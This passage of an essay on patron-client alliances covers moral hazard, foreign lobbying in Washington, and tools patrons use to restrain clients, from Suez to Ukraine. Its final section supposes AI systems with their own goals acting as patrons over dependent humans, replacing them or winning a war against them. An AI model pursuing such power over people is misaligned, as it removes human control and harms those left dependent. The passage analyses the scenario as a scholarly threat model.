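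Analyzing different kinds of promise together can also hide an effect. Benson and his colleagues suggest this is why Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2011 that defense pacts in general did not make their members more likely to start disputes. Most of those pacts were conditional.

Better evidence would come from wars that clients wanted and patrons prevented. Beckley acknowledges that he cannot fully assess these because he studied only conflicts that happened. American records show that in the 1950s Washington refused to help Rhee march north and refused to let Chiang bomb Chinese airfields. These refusals suggest that patrons' restraint explains why some wars did not happen. They are weaker evidence that protection made either man reckless, because both had wanted to reconquer lost territory before they had an American treaty.

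### Israel, the United States and Iran

Israel has no defense treaty with the United States, so studies of formal alliances leave it out. But it had good reason to expect American help against Iran, since American forces had helped shoot down missiles that Iran fired at it in 2024.

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed senior commanders, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the attack unilateral, though President Trump said he had known about it beforehand. American forces helped defend Israel from the missiles Iran fired in reply. On 22 June, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including Fordow, which was too deep underground for Israel's bombs. Trump announced a ceasefire the next day. When Israel prepared a large strike after the ceasefire began, he publicly told it to bring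 its pilots home, and it scaled the strike back.

This looks like moral hazard, because Israel began a war in which it relied on American missile defenses and could not destroy one of the main targets by itself. It is less clearly entrapment, which would require that Trump did not want to fight. He had long said that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and had threatened to bomb it if talks failed. Israel's early success may also have made an American strike look easier and safer without forcing him to order one. His order to the pilots shows that he could restrain Israel once he decided to.

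The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Rubio said the United States had struck first to reduce its casualties, because it knew Israel was going to act and expected Iran to retaliate against American forces. If that was the main reason, Israel's plans had drawn its patron into a war. Trump rejected this account and said he might have forced Israel's hand. Rubio needed to show that Americans had faced an immediate threat, and Trump did not want to seem led by a client. Neither explained why Washington had not told Israel to wait.

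Commentators disagreed about who was constraining whom as the war went on. Mondoweiss' *The time has come for Trump to choose* (2026), an opinion article in an outlet strongly critical of Israel, treated Israel as a source of entrapment and argued in June that the United States could end the war only by restraining it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel may pay the price for America's war fatigue* described a client's fear of abandonment, in which Washington would make a deal with Iran and leave Israel to face the threat alone.

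That summer, Israel was at risk of being drawn into its patron's war, which fits poorly with the idea that Israel was keeping the United States in the war. When the United States began new waves of strikes in July, Israel was noticeably absent, Knox (2026) reported in *Israel, for now, stays out of US strikes on Iran*. Officials in Jerusalem told Eichner (2026), in *Everyone wants Israel out of the US-Iran war*, that Washington was leading the campaign for now. Israel was still preparing for Iran to attack it. Crissy (2026), in *The scenarios that could draw Israel into war with Iran*, reported Western intelligence warnings that Iran might strike Israel first as Trump threatened a much larger attack.

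Israel may still have had influence in private. In mid-July, *Israel plays active role in US deliberations* (i24NEWS, 2026) cited sources who said Israel was taking part in American discussions about expanding the campaign. But *Everything depends on Trump* (Crissy, 2026) reports that by early August American jets had struck Iran for several nights without Israel, and that the Israeli government learned from a post by Trump that he had called off a major attack.

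## Lobbying inside the patron's politics

Few American decisions depend on one person, although President Trump could call off an attack on Iran without consulting Israel. Congress votes on aid, the armed services run the bases abroad, and officials in several departments decide which requests reach the president. A client that cannot persuade the patron's leader may still find supporters among these groups, or among voters, companies and journalists who can put political pressure on that leader.

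The concession condition has so far treated the patron as one actor, but a leader also counts political losses that the country does not share. Let H be what a leader expects to lose at home by refusing a client. Conceding is then better for the leader when

C < p × L + H.

Suppose a client wants aid that would cost its patron 20, and refusing carries a 0.1 chance of losing a base worth 100. The expected loss from refusing is 10, so the patron should refuse. But if the client's supporters in the patron's legislature would respond by blocking a bill worth 15 to the patron's leader, his expected loss from refusing rises to 25, and he approves the aid. The supporters can block the bill even if the client was bluffing about closing the base.

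Supporters in Congress can also make it harder to withhold aid as punishment, especially when the aid pays for goods made in their districts. In April 2024 the Senate passed an aid bill for Israel by 79 votes to 18. After President Biden held back some weapons in May, the House passed a bill meant to force him to deliver them, as Shapiro notes.

### The China lobby

The "China lobby" was a loose name for the Americans and Nationalist Chinese officials who campaigned for Chiang Kai-shek in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1948, his supporters in Congress helped him get money for arms without the usual controls. After he lost the mainland, they wanted Washington to keep supporting him and to shun the new government in Beijing.

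In 1951 the Truman administration investigated whether Chiang was paying for some of this campaign. According to *The Historical Presidency* (2024), an article based on archival evidence, Truman's advisers suspected links between illicit money from Chiang's government, unregistered lobbyists and activists connected to Senator Joseph McCarthy.

In 1953, a group later known as the Committee of One Million began campaigning against giving Beijing China's seat at the United Nations, and it collected a million signatures. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, describes how the group intimidated people who favored better relations with Beijing. The group could point to supportive opinion polls, and many politicians remembered McCarthy-era accusations that officials had "lost" China. But the group mainly lobbied Congress, which had no say in the decision about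 the seat.

*The China Lobby*, an encyclopedia article, argues that Chiang's supporters got what they wanted because of the Korean War, and especially because China entered it. Without the war, Washington might have come to terms with Mao early on, despite their efforts. The lobby therefore probably did more to preserve the policy than to create it, by making later presidents expect a political fight at home if they changed it.

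### Officials who want the client's bases

In 1961 the Kennedy administration voted for a United Nations resolution criticizing Portuguese rule in Angola. Portugal, a NATO member, let American forces use an air base in the Azores, a group of Atlantic islands, under an agreement due to expire at the end of 1962. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted they needed the base, and by late 1962 the United States was voting against resolutions on Portugal's colonies. António Salazar, Portugal's ruler, let the agreement lapse but allowed the Americans to stay without one, so they still had reason to avoid offending him.

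The possible loss of the base would have worried any president, and it also gave senior American officers a reason to argue for Portugal's position in meetings that Portuguese diplomats could not attend. Defense Priorities argues that Washington generally has little leverage over countries that host its troops because it so clearly wants to keep the troops there.

### Koreagate

South Korea combined legal lobbying with bribery in the 1970s, in an affair that newspapers called Koreagate. *Investigation of Korean-American Relations* (1978), a report by the House Subcommittee on International Organizations, drew on 1,563 interviews to reconstruct it. President Nixon's decision to withdraw an American division had alarmed President Park Chung-hee's government, which doubted that Congress would pay for the $1.5 billion in military aid Nixon had offered as compensation.

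In the fall of 1970, South Korean officials met at the Blue House, President Park Chung Hee's residence, to coordinate their lobbying in Washington. One plan would have put Tongsun Park, a businessman who knew many members of Congress, in charge of all of it. Rivalries among the officials defeated the plan, and the separate operations sometimes competed. The Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) planned to recruit congressmen, professors, journalists and clergymen. Its 1976 plan listed 65 people in the United States as targets.

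Tongsun Park earned millions of dollars in commissions on rice that South Korea bought through an American food aid program. The KCIA's plans included using rice commissions to pay for its activities, so American aid helped finance a campaign for more American aid. In 1974 an aide to President Park Chung Hee sent an envelope containing $10,000 to John Nidecker, who worked for Nixon. Nidecker had the American ambassador return it.

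The food aid also had supporters whom South Korea did not need to bribe. The subcommittee found that by 1970 the Korean economy no longer needed the program. But the Defense Department wanted to keep supporting South Korea's military budget, and the White House was using the aid to try to limit Korean textile exports. Two congressmen, Otto Passman of Louisiana and Richard Hanna of California, wanted to sell their states' surplus rice.

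American officials knew enough to act by 1971. In letters that year and the next, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told Henry Kissinger at the White House and Attorney General John Mitchell about payoffs to a congressman and congressional aides' connections to the KCIA. A full investigation began only after President Ford sent other intelligence to the Justice Department in 1975. The subcommittee blamed the delay partly on Washington's wish to keep Korean troops fighting in Vietnam. South Korea's military contribution therefore helped protect its illegal lobbying from scrutiny.

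The campaign achieved little for the risk involved. EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Members Are Implicated in Koreagate Scandal* reports that prosecutors charged Tongsun Park with 36 counts, including bribery and failing to register as a foreign agent. The subcommittee concluded that the campaign had no material effect on American troop levels or on the eventual approval of the $1.5 billion. The campaign also failed to win Americans over to President Park Chung-hee's authoritarian rule, and Congress once cut South Korea's military aid because of human rights violations.

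### Registered lobbyists

Most foreign governments that lobby Washington do so legally, by hiring Americans. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to counter Nazi propaganda, requires these agents to register with the Justice Department and report their activities. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, estimates that about 500 lobbyists work for about 750 foreign clients each year. The political scientists Pevehouse and Vabulas estimate that foreign interests account for more than a seventh of all lobbying spending in the United States.

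Japan spent the most to influence US politics in 2024, at $48.5 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Foreigners spend billions to influence US politics*. Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea also outspent Israel and Qatar. These totals are a poor guide to influence. The Quincy Institute's *New Research* (2024) found that China had spent $418 million on registered agents since 2016, more than any other country, but that most of it went to two state media outlets with tiny American audiences. The totals also exclude groups of American citizens who lobby for a foreign country on their own initiative, including the main pro-Israel organizations.

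Foreign governments may not donate to American election campaigns, but their American lobbyists may donate their own money. Brian Ballard, whose clients include Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, gave close to $50,000 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Foreign agents pump cash into campaigns ahead of 2026 elections*.

### Whether foreign lobbying changes policy

*Nudging the Needle* (Pevehouse and Vabulas 2019) tested the effect of foreign governments' lobbying on the State Department's annual human rights reports, which can affect a country's aid and trade. The study compared these reports with Amnesty International's for 1976 to 2012, scoring each from 1 to 5 for the repression it described. When a government's number of lobbying contracts rose by one standard deviation, the probability that the State Department's report would be milder than Amnesty's rose by almost 25 percent.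 The same increase shifted the State Department's own score by only about 5 percent. These estimates account for alliances, American aid, wealth and Amnesty's rating.

Chad hired its first recorded lobbyist in 1995, for about $96,000. The next year its State Department score improved from 4 to 2, while its Amnesty score stayed at 4. But Chad's president had also appointed a minister to reform the army, and the State Department cited his efforts. The improvement may reflect real reform, better presentation of it, or both.

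*Foreign Influence in US Politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan, 2024) uses FARA filings to document more than 230,000 meetings between foreign agents and American officials from 2000 to 2018. More than a quarter of the meetings with legislators involved members of the foreign affairs committees. Agents kept meeting legislators who had left powerful committees, which suggests that the agents were building long relationships as well as seeking immediate favors.

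Doubling a country's meetings with legislators was associated with roughly 7 percent more American aid, although this result was only weakly statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between countries. Doubling its meetings with a government agency was associated with roughly 18 percent more aid from that agency. The researchers acknowledge that countries with more aid at stake may simply ask for more meetings.

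Subsidies to foreign companies allow a better test, because a legislator's death ends a connection for reasons unrelated to the subsidy. After a death, companies from countries whose agents had met the legislator became 5 percentage points less likely to receive local subsidies than other foreign companies, and the amounts fell by 70 percent. This is good evidence that access is valuable. But subsidizing a factory is a much smaller decision than defending an ally, and the legislator's own district gains from the factory.

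### The argument over the Israel lobby

The political scientists Mearsheimer and Walt (2006) make the best-known claim that lobbying controls a major American policy. In *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy*, they argue that the United States supports Israel as much as it does mainly because of a loose coalition of Americans they call the "Israel Lobby", whose best-known organization is the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC). They argue that neither shared strategic interests nor moral duty can explain this level of support, and that it has endangered American security.

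Mearsheimer and Walt argue largely by elimination, so their case depends on how weak the other explanations are. American leaders may have believed that Israel was a useful ally or that they had a duty to protect it, even if Mearsheimer and Walt are right that these beliefs were mistaken. Showing that the lobby was the main cause would require examples of officials who wanted to refuse Israel but gave in to domestic pressure.

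Many critics attacked Mearsheimer and Walt's evidence. FPRI's *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2006) criticizes "large assertions supported by little or no evidence." In *A Reply to the Mearsheimer-Walt "Working Paper"*, Dershowitz (2006) accuses them of quoting out of context and presenting a conspiratorial view of history. But MERIP's *The Israel Lobby in Perspective* (2007), a critique from the left, says that almost all the charges of poor scholarship rest on misreadings of a paper full of caveats. It accepts much of what they say about the lobby's power and objects mainly to their conclusion that American policy in the Middle East would be more moderate without the lobby. It argues that Washington has had other reasons to dominate the region.

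The lobby has also lost important fights. In 1981 the Senate allowed President Reagan to sell radar planes to Saudi Arabia despite AIPAC's opposition. In 2015 Prime Minister Netanyahu spoke to Congress against President Obama's planned nuclear agreement with Iran, and AIPAC campaigned to stop the agreement, but it went ahead. These defeats are evidence against the claim that the lobby controls American policy, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that Israel's supporters can protect its aid and do political harm to a president who withholds it.

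It is also unclear how much of this influence should be attributed to Israel. AIPAC's members are American citizens lobbying their own government, and they do not always agree with the Israeli government. Israel benefits from their work, but a client state cannot direct a movement of its patron's citizens as it could a hired lobbyist.

### Factions in Moscow

The Soviet Union and China had no independent legislature or press for a client to work through, but their leaders had rivals. Khrushchev accused defeated opponents of having wanted to give up East Germany, which suggests that abandoning a client could hurt a Soviet leader politically.

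Evidence that clients deliberately used such divisions is much thinner than in the American cases. Afghanistan is one of the clearer examples. Mohammad Najibullah had run the secret police with help from the KGB before he became the country's leader in 1986. In January 1989, as Soviet troops were leaving, he asked for some of them to relieve the besieged city of Kandahar. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze supported him, but other advisers opposed it and Mikhail Gorbachev did not send the troops.

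A client of a closed regime has fewer people to lobby, and an official who argues too hard for a foreign government may look disloyal. But where only a few people decide, winning over one of them could matter more than winning over a congressman. The lack of documented cases may partly reflect secrecy, since neither Moscow nor Beijing published anything like FARA filings.

### What these methods cost the client

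The cases suggest that bargaining, lobbying and bonding, the three methods that James lists, have different drawbacks. Bargaining by threat uses up goodwill, as Rhee found when American officials discussed removing him. Lobbying costs money and can cause a scandal. It can also tie a client to one party, as when Netanyahu gave his 2015 speech at the invitation of Republican leaders and dozens of Democrats stayed away.

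A diaspora costs less than a lobbying firm, but a client cannot easily create a politically active one. *Diasporic Foreign Policy Interest Groups in the United States* argues that emigrants are more likely to organize if they have experience of democracy and are motivated by violent conflict at home. They also need leaders with money and connections. Results may take decades. In *Rippling influence*, Einertson (2026) studied a small organization of Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian Americans that has lobbied since 1961. She found that its influence came mainly from shaping how policymakers understood Eastern European security, and less from visible policy victories.

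Bonding means building close ties with the patron's leaders or institutions. British prime minister Tony Blair's closeness to President George W. Bush helped persuade Bush to take the dispute with Iraq to the United Nations in 2002. But Blair then joined the invasion of Iraq, which badly damaged his standing at home.

### Courting the leader in 2025 and 2026

Clients have put more effort into personal dealings since Trump returned to office. In May 2025 the Defense Department accepted a Boeing 747 from Qatar, worth about $400 million, for use as a presidential plane. That September, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Qatar's capital, Trump signed an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. The gift may have helped, but Qatar also hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, and Trump needed its help to negotiate with Hamas over Gaza.

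Unlike gifts, investment pledges such as South Korea's $350 billion may benefit the patron's economy as well as its leader. They lower C for both. A payment that benefits only the leader can lead him to accept a concession that is bad for his country. Weissman (2026), a critic of the administration, told a House committee that Trump's business and donor ties with foreign governments were dangerously affecting American policy. The Justice Department gave FARA enforcement a lower priority in 2025, according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2026), so outsiders may find such influence harder to detect.

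Ordinary lobbying has shifted with the change of power in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign agents look to influence conservative think tanks in Trump's Washington* reports that foreign agents now focus more on conservative research institutes and less on liberal ones. The New York Sun's *Pay to Play?* describes contracts that two poorer countries, Congo and Somalia, signed with Washington lobbyists in 2025, though richer governments can easily outspend them.

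Influence that depends on one leader may end when he leaves office. The Senate has not ratified a defense treaty with Qatar, and the next president could revoke Trump's order without asking Congress.

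## How patrons restrain their clients

Patrons mostly restrain clients by controlling something the clients need. A promise that one president can revoke, such as Trump's order protecting Qatar, gives a client less security than a treaty would, but it gives the patron something to take back. In the arithmetic used so far, each tool does D in harm to the patron and cuts the client's chance of acting from p to q. Harsher tools usually do the patron more harm, and a client can defy the patron's threat to use a tool when using it would hurt the patron more than tolerating the client.

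### Treaty wording and consultation

The mildest way for a patron to restrain a client is to promise it less. A treaty can cover only named territory, exclude wars that the client starts, or require the allies only to consult each other in a crisis. In *Careful Commitments*, a study of treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found that alliances among democracies were more likely to require consultation instead of committing members in advance to fight. They argue that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking promises, so they make promises they expect to keep.

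Narrow wording is easy to adopt when a treaty is signed, but it also shows the enemy what the patron has not promised to defend. China captured Yikiangshan only weeks after the American treaty with Taiwan had left the island out. A client can ignore the limits if it knows that its defeat would be too damaging for the patron to allow, whatever the treaty's terms. It can also evade consultation by keeping its plans secret, as Rhee did before he released the prisoners.

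### Whether Washington built its Asian treaties for control

*Powerplay* (Cha, 2010) argues that the United States designed its alliances with South Korea, Taiwan and Japan to restrain those allies. Cha defines a "powerplay" as an unequal alliance built to give the larger ally as much control as possible over the smaller one. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations feared "rogue allies", anticommunist dictators who might start a war to strengthen themselves at home. Because American leaders also believed in the domino theory, they tied these governments closely to Washington rather than abandon them. FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018) quotes Cha's view that a multilateral alliance like NATO would have "diluted" American influence by giving decisions to committees.

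The rival view is that the treaties were concessions. Eisenhower refused Rhee a pact until Rhee looked able to wreck the armistice, and Chiang proposed a pact in 1953 but waited a year to get it. Izumikawa (2020) raises a different objection in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia*, where he finds that Washington sought a multilateral alliance in Asia until the early 1960s. The allies pushed for separate ties with the United States because an American guarantee gave them far more security than they could give each other. Once they had it, they had less reason to ally among themselves. In his view, Cha overlooked this because Cha relied on documents from before the system was complete.

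Both views can be right about different decisions. Suppose a treaty means a loss of 25 units for the patron, and a war started by the client would mean a loss of 300. If the treaty's terms cut the chance of that war from 0.15 to 0.05, they reduce the patron's expected loss by 30. The patron then gains by signing, even if it would never have offered a treaty without the client's pressure. Rhee and Chiang got treaties that Washington had first refused or put off. Cha's argument better explains what Washington got in return. Washington kept the command of Rhee's army that it had held since 1950, and its notes with Taipei gave it a say over Chiang's use of force.

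### Command and supplies

A patron that commands its client's army can stop an attack before it begins, and one that controls the army's supplies can stop an attack within days, as General Clark expected in South Korea in 1953. South Korea accepted American command even after the armistice. Izumikawa cites this as evidence that some Asian governments would give up a good deal of sovereignty for a security guarantee.

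This control requires the patron to keep officers, depots and often troops in the client's country, where they may be caught in a war. Other governments will also hold the patron responsible for what the client's army does. Cutting off fuel and ammunition would weaken the client against its enemy, so when that enemy is close, the client can bet that the patron won't do it. The client can also defy the patron in ways that need no supplies, as Rhee did when he opened the prison camps with only the help of cooperative guards.

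### Conditions on aid

The political scientist Walter Ladwig compared two ways of using aid to influence a client. With inducement, the patron gives aid first, hoping that a reassured client will cooperate. With conditionality, the patron withholds aid until the client has done what it was asked to do. His book *The Forgotten Front* (2017) covers the American-backed campaigns against insurgents in the Philippines (1946-54), South Vietnam (1955-63) and El Salvador (1979-91). He used archives to reconstruct 26 occasions when the client resisted an American demand. In a review of the book, Byers (2018) reports that clients complied almost every time Washington set conditions and never when it offered only inducements.

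Washington imposed conditions on the Philippine government throughout, and that government carried out reforms and defeated its communist-led rebels. In South Vietnam, Washington offered Diem almost nothing but inducements. These two cases alone are weak evidence because the countries differed in many other ways. El Salvador is more informative because Washington changed its method there several times, as Ladwig explains in *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (Good Authority, 2016).

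President Carter put conditions on aid to push El Salvador's government toward elections, with some success. Ronald Reagan's administration also wanted reform but did not believe in threatening allies, so it offered inducements instead. By 1983 it had to accept that this was failing. At the end of that year Vice President George H. W. Bush secretly went to El Salvador and told the government that aid would stop unless it made the required reforms. Political reforms followed, and in 1984 voters elected José Napoleón Duarte president. The administration then dropped most of its conditions, reform stopped and political violence grew. As president, Bush restored the conditions to make the government negotiate with the rebels and prosecute the killers of six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. The government largely complied.

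Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, finds the conclusion convincing but doubts that the cases can be separated so neatly. Ladwig's article on El Salvador identifies sixteen episodes, only three of which involve inducement. The episodes also influenced one another, because a government that has seen Washington fail to carry out one threat will doubt the next. In the last years of the war, Washington put conditions on military aid while economic aid continued. It restored the military aid after the rebels shot down an American helicopter in 1991, and the Salvadoran army then attacked the rebels so hard that it endangered the peace talks.

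Fair (2019), in another review titled *The forgotten front*, notes that Ladwig never says which other wars he could have chosen. She also asks whether the clients were right to fear that the reforms would bring them down. Ucko gives an example of compliance that did harm. In 1984 American aid officials pushed El Salvador into austerity measures that thousands of people protested. The economy grew by only 1 percent between 1984 and 1989.

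The near-perfect record should also be treated with caution because officials are more likely to set conditions when they think they could bear to withhold the aid, and clients are most likely to believe them then. Conditions might therefore work less well on the clients whose collapse Washington fears most, although El Salvador's government gave way when it was in real danger of losing its war. The record also depends on whether measures like Diem's 1961 reform decrees, which had no effect, count as compliance.

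Conditions on aid are easy for the patron to maintain if the client complies, but if it doesn't, the patron has to withhold aid that it wanted to give. The client can ignore the conditions and still get the aid if the terms are vague or the patron keeps excusing it. In 2009 Congress tied only about 10 percent of Pakistan's military aid to American goals. In 2011 it put conditions on all aid except humanitarian aid, but in terms so broad that officials could always say Pakistan was making progress. The Obama administration also invoked national security to avoid suspending the aid. Ladwig recommends clear demands with measurable results and deadlines.

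### Public distancing

A patron can also stop praising its client, or criticize it in public. This costs no money and makes later threats more believable. Ladwig objects to the advice in the American military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual to declare strong public support for the local government. He says a government is unlikely to believe a threat to cut off its aid if an American president has called its survival vital.

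When a patron publicly criticizes its client, the client's enemies and domestic rivals hear it too. George Marshall kept his doubts about Chiang secret in 1948 to avoid encouraging the Communists. The client can ignore the criticism as long as the aid keeps arriving, and its leader may even become more popular by standing up to a foreign power.

### Suspending support: Britain at Suez

Financial pressure worked unusually fast in 1956. In July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, which would give them an excuse to seize the canal zone. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later. President Eisenhower, whom the British had deceived, wanted the troops out.

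Britain was a great power with nuclear weapons, but that autumn it depended on the United States for money. Traders were selling the pound because they expected it to lose value, and the government was spending its dollar reserves to hold the exchange rate. It needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, which Washington could block. The US Treasury made clear that there would be no help without a ceasefire. On 6 November Harold Macmillan, Britain's finance minister, told the cabinet that the reserves had fallen by £100 million in a week, about three times the actual loss, and Britain stopped fighting that night.

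Washington kept up the pressure until Britain agreed in early December to withdraw its troops. It also held back emergency oil supplies, which Britain needed because the Suez Canal was blocked. On 10 December the IMF approved $1.3 billion in support for Britain.

The pressure required little of Washington at first because it only had to refuse a request while the markets weakened the pound. Britain could have held out if it had had larger reserves, found another lender or been sure that Washington would eventually rescue the pound. A collapse of the pound would have hurt American trade and weakened NATO, but the British cabinet did not want to test how far Eisenhower would go. In the longer term, the pressure reduced Britain's influence in the Middle East and left the United States with more of the burden of defending the region.

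Israel had no comparable weakness and held out longer. It left the Sinai Peninsula only in March 1957, after Eisenhower had threatened to support United Nations sanctions and had given assurances about Israeli shipping. Leaders in Congress opposed the sanctions, so Israel had some reason to doubt that he would carry out his threat.

### Removing the leader

Removing a client's leader is the most severe tool, and it works only if the patron has a better successor. The Americans never used Everready, their plan to remove Rhee, and the 1963 coup in Saigon left them more responsible for a weaker government. Moscow distrusted Afghanistan's communist leader, Hafizullah Amin, and in December 1979 Soviet forces killed him and installed Babrak Karmal. Soviet troops then stayed for nine years to keep the new government in power.

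A client leader with no plausible successor can ignore the danger that the patron will remove him, and one who hears of such a plan can arrest his rivals or approach another power. Other clients may start to worry about their own safety.

### When clients take the patron's advice

In *Warring Friends*, Pressman (2012) studied attempts by the United States and Britain to restrain each other and American attempts to restrain Israel. He argues that the stronger ally usually gets its way if it uses its power. Whether it uses that power depends on how united its leaders are, whether the weaker ally deceives it, whether it can offer another policy, and how the dispute ranks among its security priorities.

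Pressman counts three successes among six American attempts to restrain Israel. In 1973 Israel did not strike first when it learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. In 1977 it pulled back from a small operation in Lebanon. In 1991, during the Gulf War, it did not retaliate for Iraqi missile attacks. Retaliation could have broken up the coalition against Iraq. Washington made this restraint easier by sending missile defenses and hunting the launchers itself. It also withheld the codes that Israeli pilots needed to avoid clashing with coalition aircraft. The failures include the 1967 war and the 1982 invasion of Lebanon. The same patron can therefore succeed with a client on one occasion and fail on another, but six cases from one relationship cannot show how often restraint works elsewhere.

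Fear of losing an alliance can also make a country accept an enemy's demand. *To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds 2014) mathematically models a challenger, its target and the target's ally. Suppose the target would gain 10 by resisting a demand, but ignoring its ally's advice to concede carries a 0.3 chance of ending an alliance worth 50. The expected loss is 15, so the target concedes. If the alliance were worth only 20, the expected loss would be 6 and the target would resist.

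The statistical analysis supported the prediction that targets that value an alliance highly can be more willing to settle. When a client faces a threat, an alliance may therefore both deter the enemy and moderate the client. The finding is less relevant to Rhee and Chiang, who wanted to start wars themselves.

### American pressure on Ukraine, 2025-26

On 3 March 2025, three days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued on camera in the Oval Office, Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine. It soon stopped sharing intelligence too. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored both.

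Ukraine gave way almost as quickly as Britain had at Suez, and for a similar reason. It used American intelligence to find targets and detect incoming missiles, and its European allies could not replace that intelligence in a week. But Ukraine lost little by accepting the ceasefire, because it would begin only if Russia also accepted, and Putin did not.

Washington asked for much more that November. Its 28-point peace plan required Ukraine to give up the part of the Donetsk region it still held, and Trump wanted an answer by Thanksgiving. Zelensky negotiated changes to the plan rather than refusing it outright, and the deadline passed.

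The next major threat concerned Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries and other energy sites. Goncharova's *US threatens to halt weapons procurement for Ukraine over strikes* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that American officials made the threat in calls to Kyiv and European capitals on 10 and 11 October 2026. They said Washington might suspend the program through which allies buy American weapons for Ukraine and stop sharing intelligence unless the attacks ended. Two European officials told CNN the same, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). Kent's *How reliant is Ukraine on US support* (2026) reports that Kyiv had also accused Washington of withholding key military support.

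On 11 October Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to stop attacking energy sites. Zelensky's office said it knew of no agreement, and Russia struck a power plant in Kharkiv after the announcement. Zelensky had said Ukraine would stop its attacks only if Russia did the same.

When Washington suspended arms deliveries in March 2025, it was withholding weapons it had paid for, but ending the arms program would stop allies from paying for American weapons. European money also made Ukraine less dependent on Washington, though Ukraine still relied on American intelligence as much as before. On 19 November Trump telephoned a meeting of Ukraine's supporters in Berlin and told them to stop wasting money on the war, according to European officials cited in YAC News' *Trump presses Europe to stop funding Ukraine war, officials say* (2026). Ukraine faced a gap of about €70 billion in its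 2027 finances. The European Commission had proposed a loan of up to €45 billion, but Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic opposed it, and EU leaders still had no deal late on 26 November.

The White House wanted a peace agreement by early January 2027, before Democrats took control of Congress, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Meduza's *European official fears Ukraine may have to make major concessions* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump pushes Ukraine-Russia peace deal by January before Democrats take Congress* describes fears in Kyiv that Zelensky would have to accept Moscow's terms before then. Zelensky also had a reason to delay past the deadline, because he could expect more support from the new Congress.

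Pressure on Ukraine could not produce a settlement without Russia's consent. In early December Zelensky was still asking Trump to force Putin into talks, according to h.ua's *Zelensky urged Trump to change his approach to Putin* (2026). Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had told senators that treating Putin with respect was the only way to get him to negotiate. Secretary of State Rubio told NATO colleagues that Russia was not yet serious about peace talks, and CIA director John Ratcliffe thought Putin was unlikely to consider a diplomatic settlement before spring.

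## Which of these mechanisms would work on an AI patron

The patrons in every case so far were governments run by people, and some of their clients' leverage depended on that. An AI patron would be an AI system that had its own goals and that humans depended on for protection or resources. Suppose several such systems competed for energy, computer chips or territory, and each group of humans relied on one or more of them. Nobody has observed such a relationship, so the only way to judge whether a mechanism would work is to ask what it requires of the patron and whether an AI system would meet that requirement.

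Some requirements of these mechanisms come from the patron's situation, such as having a rival or needing something that only the client can supply. Others come from how human leaders think and human governments work, including scarce attention, sympathy, shame, reluctance to write off past spending, and elections. An AI patron might share a few of these human traits, since today's models learn from human writing, but a client could not count on it.

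### Doing without the client

The most important difference from the Cold War is that an AI patron might be able to replace or absorb its clients easily, which Cold War patrons could rarely do. George Marshall, for example, thought Washington lacked the people to take over China's government. An AI system that could copy itself and run machines might have all the administrators and workers it needed.

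This gives the patron a further choice besides conceding, refusing and disciplining the client. Let A be what the patron would lose by taking over the client's work or giving it to someone else. The patron never gains by conceding more than A, however believable the client's threat. Suppose the patron would lose 20 by conceding, 30 by refusing and 25 by disciplining the client. It concedes if A is 200, as it might have been in the Cold War, and replaces the client if A is only 5.

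Replacement would destroy resources if it led to a fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a war between humans and AIs that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI side had a 95 percent chance of winning, it could expect 76 percent from a war and the humans only 4 percent. Both would still gain from a peaceful deal, but the humans would have to accept almost any terms. If the AI side could also win without destroying anything, it would lose nothing by fighting.

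### What each mechanism requires

| Mechanism | What it requires of the patron | Type of requirement | Would it work on an AI patron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring more and watching more closely | Many other concerns, too little time and poor local knowledge | Unequal stakes are structural; scarce attention is mostly human | Partly. Copies could supply attention, but the patron might still care less about the issue. |
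| Agreeing and then not complying | Reliance on work it cannot do itself or cannot reward credibly | Structural | Only for work that the patron still needs humans to do. |
| Threatening to change sides | A rival that wants the client and has no deal with the patron | Structural | Yes, while AI patrons compete. No, if they agree not to bid. |
| Threatening to collapse | A serious loss if the client fails | Structural, though sympathy and past spending can add to it | Only if the AI needs humans or cares what happens to them. |
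| Threatening to wreck a policy | A plan that the client can disrupt and the patron cannot easily protect | Structural | Possibly at first, but less as the patron takes over the work involved. |
| Tying the patron to exposed territory | A belief that losing the position would endanger something larger | Structural, with some human fear of humiliation | Probably not, if the patron can move or replace what is there. |
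| Exploiting its reputation | Others who judge it by how it treats clients | Structural in repeated dealings; shame is human | Possibly, if other AI systems care how it treats humans. |
| Threatening to build nuclear weapons | A client that could become dangerous or independent, and no cheap way to stop it | Structural | Weakly, because a patron far ahead in technology could probably block the program. |
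| Lobbying inside its politics | Leaders with rivals, voters or agencies to satisfy | Mostly human | Probably not on a unified system, but possibly on a divided one. |

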